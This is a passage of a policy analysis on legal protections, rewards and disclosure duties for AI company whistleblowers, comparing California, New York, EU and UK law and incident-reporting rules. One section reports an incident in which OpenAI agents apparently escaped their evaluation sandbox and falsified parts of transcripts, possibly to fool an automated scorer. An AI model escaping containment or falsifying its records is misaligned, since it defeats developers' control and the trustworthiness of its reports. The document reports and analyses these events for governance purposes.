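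Lawsuits increased by 6.9 per cent where rewards rose. The Department of Justice spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average case and joined a larger share of cases, and more cases ended in a settlement. These figures should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted baseless claims. Whistleblowers were also no less likely to raise the problem inside the company first. This agrees with the laboratory result that rewards increase reporting without weakening other motives much. However, people who sue under the Act have already accepted the idea of being paid, so the data would not include anyone whom the money put off.

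According to the whistleblowers' lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, only 21 per cent of cases involved no retaliation by the company, and in more than a third the company fired the whistleblower. Dyck and colleagues had found that 82 per cent of 17 employees lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Most of the people in the lawsuits never became famous, so fame alone cannot explain the high rates of retaliation among Beri and Baker's whistleblowers. However, lawsuits tend to overrepresent cases that went badly.

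The long-term costs look smaller. Whistleblowers' annual income was about $6,500, or 8.6 per cent, lower than that of similar colleagues at the same company, while the expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of lost income. However, Dey and colleagues used the median income of each person's neighbourhood as the measure of that person's income. Somebody who lost a job but stayed in the same house would show no loss, so the true cost may be considerably higher.

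A reward of this size would matter less to a highly paid AI engineer, but it might still affect her decision. Suppose the $140,000 is an average that includes people who won nothing. If the regulator has a 0.2 chance of acting, this is equivalent to a $700,000 payment if she succeeds, which would reduce her threshold from $1.7 million to $1 million. The greater difficulty is funding the reward, because rewards under the False Claims Act are a share of money that the government has lost and recovered. If a dangerous model has not yet hurt anyone, there may be no recovery to share, and a fixed payment or a share of a fine would need a different law.

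Rewards may also prevent fraud that nobody would otherwise have reported. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created whistleblower rewards of 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the SEC collects, available from 2011. Their effect is hard to measure because the law applied to almost every listed US company at once, leaving no obvious comparison group. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) uses companies in which certain state pension funds had invested, because those states already rewarded people who exposed accounting fraud at such companies. The new federal rewards should therefore have changed these companies' behaviour less.

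Companies that were new to this risk responded more. Their F-scores, which estimate the risk of accounting fraud from published accounts, fell by up to 22 per cent, according to Chicago Booth. In a separate post, Berger and Lee suggest that worried managers tighten their controls to find and correct fraud before a whistleblower reports it. But an F-score is only an estimate, and a company might lower it by hiding fraud better.

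If AI managers responded in the same way, a reward could improve safety testing even if nobody claimed it. But regulators have no equivalent of the F-score for AI safety, because developers do not publish standardised reports of their tests.

### From thousands of companies to a handful

Research outside AI mostly counts events that an authority has defined, such as lawsuits, settlements or safety violations. If an engineer reports a failed test to an AI regulator, the regulator may find that the company broke no rule. The report would then count as baseless in statistics like these, even if the model was dangerous. If the harm never occurs, people may never learn whether the engineer was right.

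There are also too few frontier developers to repeat this research in AI. Dey and colleagues needed thousands of lawsuits to detect an increase of 6.9 per cent. Suppose that a new law made AI staff 6.9 per cent more likely to report, and that the reports were independent of one another. A researcher comparing equal periods before and after the law would need about 1,700 reports from the earlier period to distinguish the increase from chance. If staff across all the developers sent regulators 100 reports a year, the researcher would need 17 years of records from before the law and another 17 from after it. Only a much larger effect, such as a doubling of reports, would be detectable within about a year.

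## Whistleblower laws in force

It will be many years before there are enough reports from AI company insiders to show statistically whether a law works, so an insider has to judge her protection from the law's text. She needs to know whether it covers people in her position, whether it covers the kind of problem she has found, whom she may tell, how sure she must be, and what she can recover if the company punishes her anyway. A report that fails even one of the first four tests has no protection under that law, however important it is.

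The second question causes the most trouble in AI because most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law.

### California's two laws

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies to employees in every industry and was last amended in 2023, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). SB 53 added protections for the staff of frontier developers from 1 January 2026. The table compares the two laws, using the texts in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

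| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any employee | A "covered employee" of a frontier developer, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Reporting what | A violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | A violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
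| To whom | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with that authority |

Both laws require the employee to have "reasonable cause to believe" that her report is right, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake.

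A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
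- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and requires large ones to follow their own published safety frameworks. Any employee can report a breach of these rules under section 1102.5, even if SB 53's own whistleblower protections do not cover her. If the engineer finds that her company left the failed test out of its public report, and the omission makes its account of catastrophic risk materially misleading, she can tell the attorney general. But she may have no violation to report if the company describes the test accurately and releases the model anyway, unless the release breaks the company's own framework.

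Section 1102.5 also protects reports that are part of an employee's job, so an employer cannot rely on the argument that a red-teamer who reports a danger is only doing ordinary work. SB 53 has no such clause, but an employer would struggle to make that argument under it because it protects only people whose job is to deal with these risks.

Trade secrets are a bigger problem for staff not covered by SB 53's whistleblower provisions. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against employees who reveal trade secrets, and a company could claim that the details of a safety test are a trade secret. SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain no such exception. A member of the safety team may therefore be safer sending a document to the attorney general than a product engineer who sends the same one.

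It can be hard to tell which companies SB 53 covers. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or have started a training run meant to exceed that amount, and treats those with more than $500 million in annual revenue as large. In January 2026, the legal research group LawAI could identify only two such developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as large, according to its *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That count is nearly a year old, and companies do not always publish how much computing power they use, though their staff are better placed to know.

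Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform officers and directors of reports at least quarterly, excluding anyone the report accuses. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53. The law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report, which is easier if only a small safety team is allowed to use the channel.

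### Dangers that break no law

Before SB 53 passed, LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* illustrated the main gap in California law with an example in which a company releases a model even though tests show it can give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon, once the user gets around its safeguards. Section 1102.5 would not have protected a tester who told the government, because the company had broken no law.

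SB 53 now covers that example if the tester is a covered employee. It leaves out dangers that are smaller, more spread out or of a different kind. LawAI's second example is a model that gives excellent advice on conventional explosives. Bombs are not on SB 53's list of weapons, so the danger would not count even if it threatened hundreds of lives. A cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out would not count either, however large. Gantt adds chatbots that encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. Such chatbots could hurt many people, but one at a time instead of in a single incident.

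The 50-person threshold is also hard to apply. An engineer may know that a model makes an attack easier but not whether the attack would kill 10 people or 100. She need not prove the figure, but she must guess whether a judge would find her estimate reasonable, and LawAI expects this uncertainty to deter some people from disclosing.

Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law could therefore be sued over what she reported, as well as lose her job.

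### The dispute over SB 53

An earlier version of SB 53 would have protected more people. An earlier analysis by the California Legislature described protection for both employees and contractors. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, removed contractors, board members and most employees from the definition of a whistleblower. The expert panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended covering contractors and third parties.

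Several early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in technology companies, called the narrower scope concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said the law required whistleblowers to have "a crystal ball". Luskin (2025) also criticized the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credited it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

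Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly, and that AI companies had legitimate worries about their trade secrets. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, stressed that it protects people who report a dangerous practice even if the practice is legal. He called this a "very bold new step", although laws for aviation, cars and railways already did the same. He said he could not recall the details of the late amendments.

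Some of the criticism goes too far. Covered employees may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, and a risk counts if it is foreseeable. The Public Press reported that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred, which seems to confuse this rule with the definition of "critical safety incidents". Most of those incidents do involve actual harm, but they determine which employees the law covers, not what they may report. Rosenberg's crystal ball is also an exaggeration, because the law requires reasonable cause, not proof. The newspaper also describes eligibility too narrowly, since every employee can still report violations under section 1102.5. LawAI thinks the definition of a covered employee probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps information security staff, but a court may have to decide.

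Some changes strengthened the bill. The draft analysed in LawAI's earlier guide set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and did not clearly stop companies from using individual contracts to silence staff. The final law lowered the threshold to 50 and explicitly prohibits using contracts this way.

The critics' strongest point is that the law dropped contractors. Gandhi's worry about trade secrets does not explain this well, because the law protects only reports made inside the company or to public authorities, and it exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. Allowing reports to fewer recipients could have protected secrets without excluding the people who test the models. The industry may have wanted more than it got. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, two technology groups opposed the bill outright and three business groups opposed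 it unless amended, while Anthropic supported it.

### What retaliation costs the company

If a company punishes a covered employee, she must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. A 2023 law, SB 497, also helps employees. Ganz and Koch cite it as the model for a rule that treats punishment within 90 days of a protected report as retaliation by default.

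This could help in disputes like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, where the company cited misconduct and kept its evidence private. In court, an employer that claimed misconduct would have to produce its evidence. But the employee would first need to show that she had made a legally protected report.

A judge can also order a company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. It may help an engineer more than damages awarded years later.

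Section 1102.5 allows a penalty of only up to $10,000 per violation, which goes to the employee. That is 0.002 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. A large developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million. Even if the engineer were certain to receive the $10,000, it would lower her reporting threshold by only $15,000, from $1.7 million. Damages could matter far more. If she thought she had an even chance of recovering 80 per cent of what retaliation cost her, her threshold would fall to $1.1 million.

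No official figures on the use of SB 53 have been published yet. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. The totals need not include reports from other employees. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is unlikely to show how whistleblowers are using the law, because it concerns the company's conduct towards the public and the state.

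Congress could also override SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reported in March that the White House wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Section 1102.5 might survive because it is a general employment law, but employees would lose the transparency rules whose violation they can now report.

### New York's wider standard

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who report something their employer does that they reasonably believe creates a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. The section sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough. It also protects contractors, and it covers reports made as part of a person's job.

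A worker may report a problem to a supervisor or a public body. Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor. She need not do so, for instance, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it. If the company retaliates, she can sue for reinstatement and lost pay.

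New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally included whistleblower protections for employees, contractors and corporate officers of AI developers. Amendments in March 2026 removed those protections, according to Cooley, and the rest of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. AI staff lose less protection than it might seem, because section 740 already covers more people and more dangers than SB 53 does, but they don't get the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires.

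Illinois has a similar general standard. According to LawAI, its whistleblower law protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. These examples weaken the argument that a broad standard is unworkable, because both states apply it to ordinary businesses that also have trade secrets. But a state's employment law generally protects people who work in that state, and most frontier AI staff work in California.

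### The federal patchwork

No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in the United States. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, including railways, food and workplace safety, but none for AI.

Among the whistleblower laws in force, securities law comes closest to protecting AI company insiders. It protects employees of listed companies who report that the company misled investors, but not those who report only a danger. Employees cannot waive this protection by contract, even in an arbitration agreement.

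Employees may also doubt that anyone will act on their reports. The SEC set up a unit in February 2025 to pursue fraud involving new technologies, including AI. By March 2026 it had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). The law firm warns companies that the time limit for fraud cases will outlast the current administration, so a report that officials ignore today could still lead to a case under the next one.

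An employee whom no statute protects may still be able to sue under judge-made law. Courts in many states forbid employers to fire people for reasons that violate a clear public policy, such as protecting public safety. LawAI cautions that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether such a claim will succeed. A claim may help an employee who has already lost her job, but the possibility of bringing one gives her little confidence when she is deciding whether to disclose.

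### The European Union's Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers a far wider group than California's law does. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as people who work for a company's suppliers. Some protections extend to colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report, and to a firm that the whistleblower owns or works for. If an outside tester reported a developer, the developer could not lawfully retaliate against the tester's organisation.

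To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach the Directive covers. She can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. She can go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. California law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency.

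The Directive lists many forms of retaliation, and several apply directly to AI testers, including refusing to renew a temporary contract, cancelling a contract for services, and blacklisting someone across an industry. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. In California, she would normally need some evidence linking the report to the harm. The Directive also entitles her to full compensation, and no employment contract can remove these rights. She is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

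But the Directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, added breaches of that Act. Protection for reporting them applies from 2 August 2026. Before then, an insider had to fit her concern into a field already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

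Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says that amendments to the EU AI Act came into force just before that date, on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes as later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, wider permission to use personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. It does not list a later start for whistleblower protection among them.

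The delay still reduces the number of breaches whistleblowers can report. Many rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and ignoring them before then is usually not a breach. The delay matters less at frontier developers, since the AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August.

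The definition of a breach also includes conduct that is technically lawful but would "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules. An engineer could rely on this to report her company for splitting a training run between two subsidiaries to stay below a legal limit. It is less clear that she could rely on it to report a danger the rules never addressed.

In a guide they wrote before August, Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Karl Koch of AIWI also think it is unclear whether the law covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law, and in 2024 the Commission found that several had done this badly. An insider's protection in practice may therefore depend on the country.

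### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for reporting AI Act breaches at the end of November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, says employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it anonymously, in any official EU language. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether the case falls under its powers, and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Commission presents the tool as part of its enforcement work in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

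Staff at the office can question an anonymous source through a secure inbox. This avoids the drawback of anonymity in the earlier calculation, where the regulator was less likely to act because it could not question the engineer.

Not everyone who uses the tool gets legal protection. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities. But according to Koivula and Koch, the working relationship must fall under EU law, either because the person is based in the EU or because she has an EU employment contract. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract can send a report, but would have to rely on secrecy or American law. AIWI suggests that some US insiders may qualify for protection through the SEC and advises them to ask a lawyer first.

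### The promise in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out steps developers can take to comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not Meta. They agree not to retaliate "in any form" against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if that person got the information through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it (quoted in Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). They must also remind their workers of their whistleblower policy every year.

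This promise goes further than the Directive because it covers information about a systemic risk even if that information reveals no breach of law. The words "any person" also seem to cover contractors, and nothing in the quoted text limits the promise to Europe. It therefore addresses the gap that section 1102.5 leaves.

It is unclear how a victim could use the Code's promise not to retaliate. The Code binds only companies that chose to sign it, and the Commission enforces the AI Act. A contractor who lost her work could complain that the company had broken its promise, and the AI Office might treat this as evidence of poor compliance. She would probably find it much harder to win compensation based on the Code alone. The promise may help most as a deterrent, because a company that relies on the Code has a reason not to violate it openly.

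### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no whistleblower law specific to AI, but its general law can protect disclosures even when nobody has broken the law. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest and that their information tends to show one of several problems, such as a danger to somebody's health or safety. The Act counts agency staff and some contractors as workers, but it may not cover people who run their own business.

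Under British law, a worker can make a protected report to her employer or to a regulator that the government has listed for the subject concerned. Reports to anyone else have to meet stricter conditions. Britain has no general AI regulator, so an insider at an AI company has to work out which existing regulator is responsible for the danger she has found. If she chooses correctly and loses her job for reporting, an employment tribunal can award compensation with no upper limit. A contract term that would prevent a protected report has no legal force.

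### One danger under every law

Suppose a self-employed contractor tests an unreleased model and finds that it can guide an untrained person through making a bomb. She thinks this could lead to about 20 deaths. The company has followed its safety framework, told the truth about its tests and broken no rule. She warns a regulator in confidence, and the company ends her contract. Now suppose an employee on the company's safety team makes the same report and loses her job.

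The table gives the likely result for each, assuming that each of them works where the law applies.

| Law | Contractor | Safety-team employee |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Not protected: she is not an employee, and the company broke no rule | Not protected: the company broke no rule |
| California, SB 53 | Not protected: she is not an employee, and the danger is too small and of the wrong kind | Not protected: the law covers her, but not this danger |
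| New York, section 740 | Probably protected, if she told the company first or an exception applies | Probably protected, on the same condition |
| US securities law | Not protected, unless the company misled investors | Not protected, unless the company misled investors |
| EU Directive and Article 87 | Uncertain: the law covers her, but she needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | Uncertain, for the same reason |
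| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful: bombs are not among its four specified risks | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| United Kingdom | Probably protected, if she counts as a worker and chose the right regulator | Probably protected, if she chose the right regulator |

In California, the contractor could argue that she is really an employee. LawAI thinks this might work for someone who has worked full-time for one company on a long contract. Being classified as an employee would not help her here, because the employee has no protection either.

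In the EU, whether the tester is protected depends on how broadly a court reads the AI Act. Providers of the most advanced models have a duty to address risks of large-scale harm. The tester might reasonably believe that releasing the model breaches this duty, in which case she would not lose protection if the AI Office later disagreed. But 20 deaths from a conventional bomb may fall outside the risks that the duty was written for.

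If the model instead gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon that could kill 60 people, SB 53 would protect the safety-team employee in California but still not the contractor, who would have no clear protection under either state law if she reported it. Both would have a much stronger case in the EU, where the duty explicitly includes chemical risks, and the Code's promise would apply to both.

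A lie by the company might not help either of them in the original example. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. A false statement about the bomb tests might not fall into either category. The employee would then need to find another law the company had broken, such as one against misleading consumers.

### Telling an auditor

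All these laws protect at least some people who tell a regulator or a superior. California's and New York's laws do not list outside auditors among the recipients of protected reports. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. Neither Californian law would appear to protect those conversations, even if he had used them to reveal a crime. He would have a stronger claim if he had told a manager the same thing.

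Europe offers two ways to protect staff who report to an auditor, but both depend on the company's agreement. The Directive lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel, so staff could make protected reports to an auditor that had this role. British law treats a report to an outsider as a report to the employer if the employer's procedure authorises it.

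## Disclosure duties and ways for auditors to get candid answers

A law against retaliation still leaves engineers free to say nothing, whereas anyone with a legal duty to disclose commits an offence by staying silent.

### How a duty changes the decision

In the earlier calculation, the engineer lost nothing by keeping quiet. Suppose a law required her personally to report the failed test. Let F be what the penalty would cost her, and z the chance that somebody finds out she knew and said nothing. She then reports if

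V > dE + (qL − zF)/p

If F is $1 million and z is 0.1, her threshold falls from $1.7 million to $1.2 million. The duty may also make retaliation less likely, because a manager can hardly call legally required disclosure disloyal, and her colleagues know she had no choice. If q also falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the threshold is $0.7 million.

A duty to disclose also changes the volunteer's dilemma. Without it, an employee who knows about a problem has more reason to wait for someone else to report it when more of her colleagues know too. Under a duty, any of those colleagues could file a report that reveals she knew, so z rises with the size of the group. The danger is that the group instead agrees that nobody will talk.

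The AI laws now in force put reporting duties on companies, so F and z apply to the employer, but the engineer benefits indirectly. If her manager wants to leave the failure out of a report to the state, she can say that the omission may be illegal, which is easier than accusing the manager of dishonesty.

### What AI companies must report

Kodama and Chen set out the deadlines for incident reports. The table adds the maximum penalties. The New York figures are the ones Governor Hochul's office announced when she signed the RAISE Act.

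| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation |
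| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Similar incidents | 72 hours | New York State | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with deadlines from the Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

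The EU's Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports must analyse the root cause and describe the chain of events. A report like Cruise's second one, which offered no updates, would fall far short of these requirements.

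California's penalties are limited in scope and size. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, the maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be €15 million.

California's deadline also runs from the day the developer "discovers" the incident. If an engineer notices an incident three weeks before her manager hears of it, a court may have to decide which date counts as the developer's discovery.

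### An attack that California's law may not have covered

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 showed how much the triggers can miss. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack, because nobody had died or been hurt and the damage was not catastrophic. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED.

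This second reason is debatable. The exclusion applies only to deceptive behaviour in tests designed to provoke it, whereas OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well models can exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. A prosecutor could argue that the agents did this to deceive the developer and escape its controls, and OpenAI could answer that they were trying to fool an automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

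The EU's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better, but the Commission could not enforce it until August. It is also unclear how far the EU's rules apply to the main model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the attack. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and California's did so in September. Both subpoenas came after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

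### Liability for false and misleading statements

The engineer's failed test has hurt nobody, so the company doesn't have to file an incident report. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is more relevant to her, because the company could violate it by describing the passed tests and omitting the failed one in a summary of internal risks.

The law exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the engineer never told the person who wrote the summary what she knew, the writer was honest, and the company may escape liability unless it should have asked the engineer. The rule therefore strongly discourages executives from writing what they know is false, but gives them less reason to find out what is true.

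Auditors can make it harder to plead ignorance by asking for "written representations", which are signed statements, usually from managers, that confirm particular facts. Homewood and colleagues include these among the evidence a reviewer can collect. If each team leader had to sign a statement that the auditor had received every failed test, the engineer's manager would have to either ask her or sign without checking.

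Federal law makes it a crime for an individual to lie to a federal agency or conceal a material fact from it. But silence is usually criminal concealment only if the person had a duty to speak. In 2008 an appeals court threw out concealment convictions against David Safavian, an official who had left facts out of what he told government ethics officers. The court found that no law had required him to volunteer them. A precise disclosure duty can therefore make such an omission illegal.

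### Personal duties in nuclear power

American nuclear law requires directors and responsible officers of companies that run nuclear plants, or supply parts important to their safety, to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. They have two days to give a first notice and 30 days to follow it in writing. An officer who knowingly and consciously fails to notify the NRC can be fined personally.

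The NRC's rules also set deadlines for informing that officer. When staff discover a departure from the technical requirements, the company normally has 60 days to evaluate it. If it proves to be a reportable defect, the company must tell a responsible officer within five working days. The 60 days start even if staff have not decided that the problem is dangerous. An equivalent rule for AI would require someone to evaluate the engineer's failed test even if she suspected it was a fluke.

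An officer need not report a defect if he actually knows that the NRC has already been adequately informed. An officer who only assumes that a colleague has told the regulator, as some of Cruise's staff may have assumed, must still report it.

It is hard to say how much these duties have increased reporting. They have covered the whole American nuclear industry since the 1970s, so there are no comparable plants without them. A separate law also protects nuclear workers from retaliation, so if reports had risen, it would be unclear whether the duties or that law had caused the increase.

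### Confidential reports in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System encourages pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew to report hazards and mistakes, including their own, but does not require them to. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, started a reporting scheme in 1975. A year later it arranged for NASA, which has no such power, to receive the reports instead. The FAA expected people to be more willing to confide in NASA, whose staff remove names and other identifying details before they analyse a report.

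A pilot who broke a rule also gains something by reporting. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she:

- sent the report within ten days;
- broke the rule inadvertently;
- was not involved in an accident or a crime;
- has had no other violation established against her in the previous five years.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received well over a million reports. This shows that people in a profession with strict rules will describe their own errors when they trust the recipient and have something to gain. The system is not a controlled test, though, and it attracts reports of honest mistakes because those earn immunity. It therefore provides much less evidence about deliberate concealment.

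A similar system could suit an AI engineer who reran a failed test, kept the second result and later regretted it. Removing her name would protect her less than it protects a pilot, because a detailed account of one model's failure might identify a single team at one company. Hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft in the United States, and many make the same mistakes.

### Whether liability discourages looking

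The obvious objection to all these duties is that a company can avoid discovering an incident by not running the tests that would reveal it. Employees can also discuss problems in person, which leaves no written record for prosecutors. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may move sensitive discussions to untraceable channels if they expect reviewers to examine their messages.

Lawmakers can require companies to run tests and keep records. Signatories to the EU's Code must evaluate their models and keep documentation of incidents for at least five years. California can fine a large developer that skips a test it promised in its safety framework, but the company writes the framework and can promise less next time.

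Not knowing about a danger is also a poor defence once a model has hurt someone. A court deciding whether the company was negligent can ask what a careful developer would have known, and may judge a missing test as harshly as a failed one. This argument is weaker for dangers that never cause visible harm, because no one sues over them.

Immunity for prompt reports, as in aviation, would address the fear more directly. Brundage and colleagues propose narrower "safe harbors" that protect good-faith safety research and auditing as long as the auditors follow established good practice. They want to avoid a gap in liability. If a developer could escape all responsibility by reporting a danger, it might report and then release the model anyway. A safer rule would stop regulators from using the report as evidence but leave the company liable for what it does next.

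No one knows how often fear of liability stops AI companies from testing. The prospect of an investigation does not silence everyone, since Cruise staff wrote frankly about the crash in channels that lawyers later searched. Still, companies can see that disclosure carries legal risk. As of KQED's July article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models breaking out of their test environments. By December, two states had subpoenaed OpenAI and one had sued it.

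### Interviews and written permission

Even if a company has a duty to disclose, an auditor often needs an engineer to explain what happened. To make staff more candid, Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies offer anonymous surveys and private interviews, and make the anonymity credible. They also recommend that companies explain exactly what confidentiality agreements cover and what staff should share with the reviewer.

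Interviews are credibly anonymous only if the invitations do not reveal who the likely sources are. If an auditor asks to see only the four people who ran a test, their manager will know that any criticism came from one of them. An auditor could instead interview 40 people, each without a company lawyer present, and report only what at least two sources support. This would take longer, and many of the 40 would have nothing to add.

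Employees may also fear being punished for telling an auditor more than they were allowed to, and written permission can address this. In the dispute over Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI, a letter stating which subjects he could discuss with METR, and through which channels, would have given both sides a record of what was permitted. Ideally, the company would sign such a letter before the audit and give the auditor a copy, so that a manager could not quietly narrow the permission later.

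Homewood and colleagues also mention bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaking the rules, but a team bonus for a review that finds no problems gives every member a reason to help hide one. A bonus for reporting problems to the reviewer would avoid this, though it might encourage trivial reports.

Auditors can also rely less on any one person's courage. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers sit in on meetings, talk informally with staff and follow a workflow from start to finish. An auditor who watches an engineer run a test will learn where the system stores results, including those from discarded runs. The engineer then only has to explain a log entry, which is much safer than being the sole source of an accusation.

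For deeper audits, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to staff interviews, governance records, training processes and information on how computing power is allocated. The computing information could help auditors detect large tests whose results nobody wrote down, because those tests still use computing time. They suggest that only some of the auditors read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system summarise it for them. They would let the company correct factual errors in the findings, and would give the full report to its board and sometimes to regulators.

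Homewood and colleagues think employees and managers may cooperate more openly with a review if the company publishes nothing about it. But then the review gives outsiders no assurance. Publishing a summary and giving the details to a regulator would preserve some of that openness while giving outsiders some assurance.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

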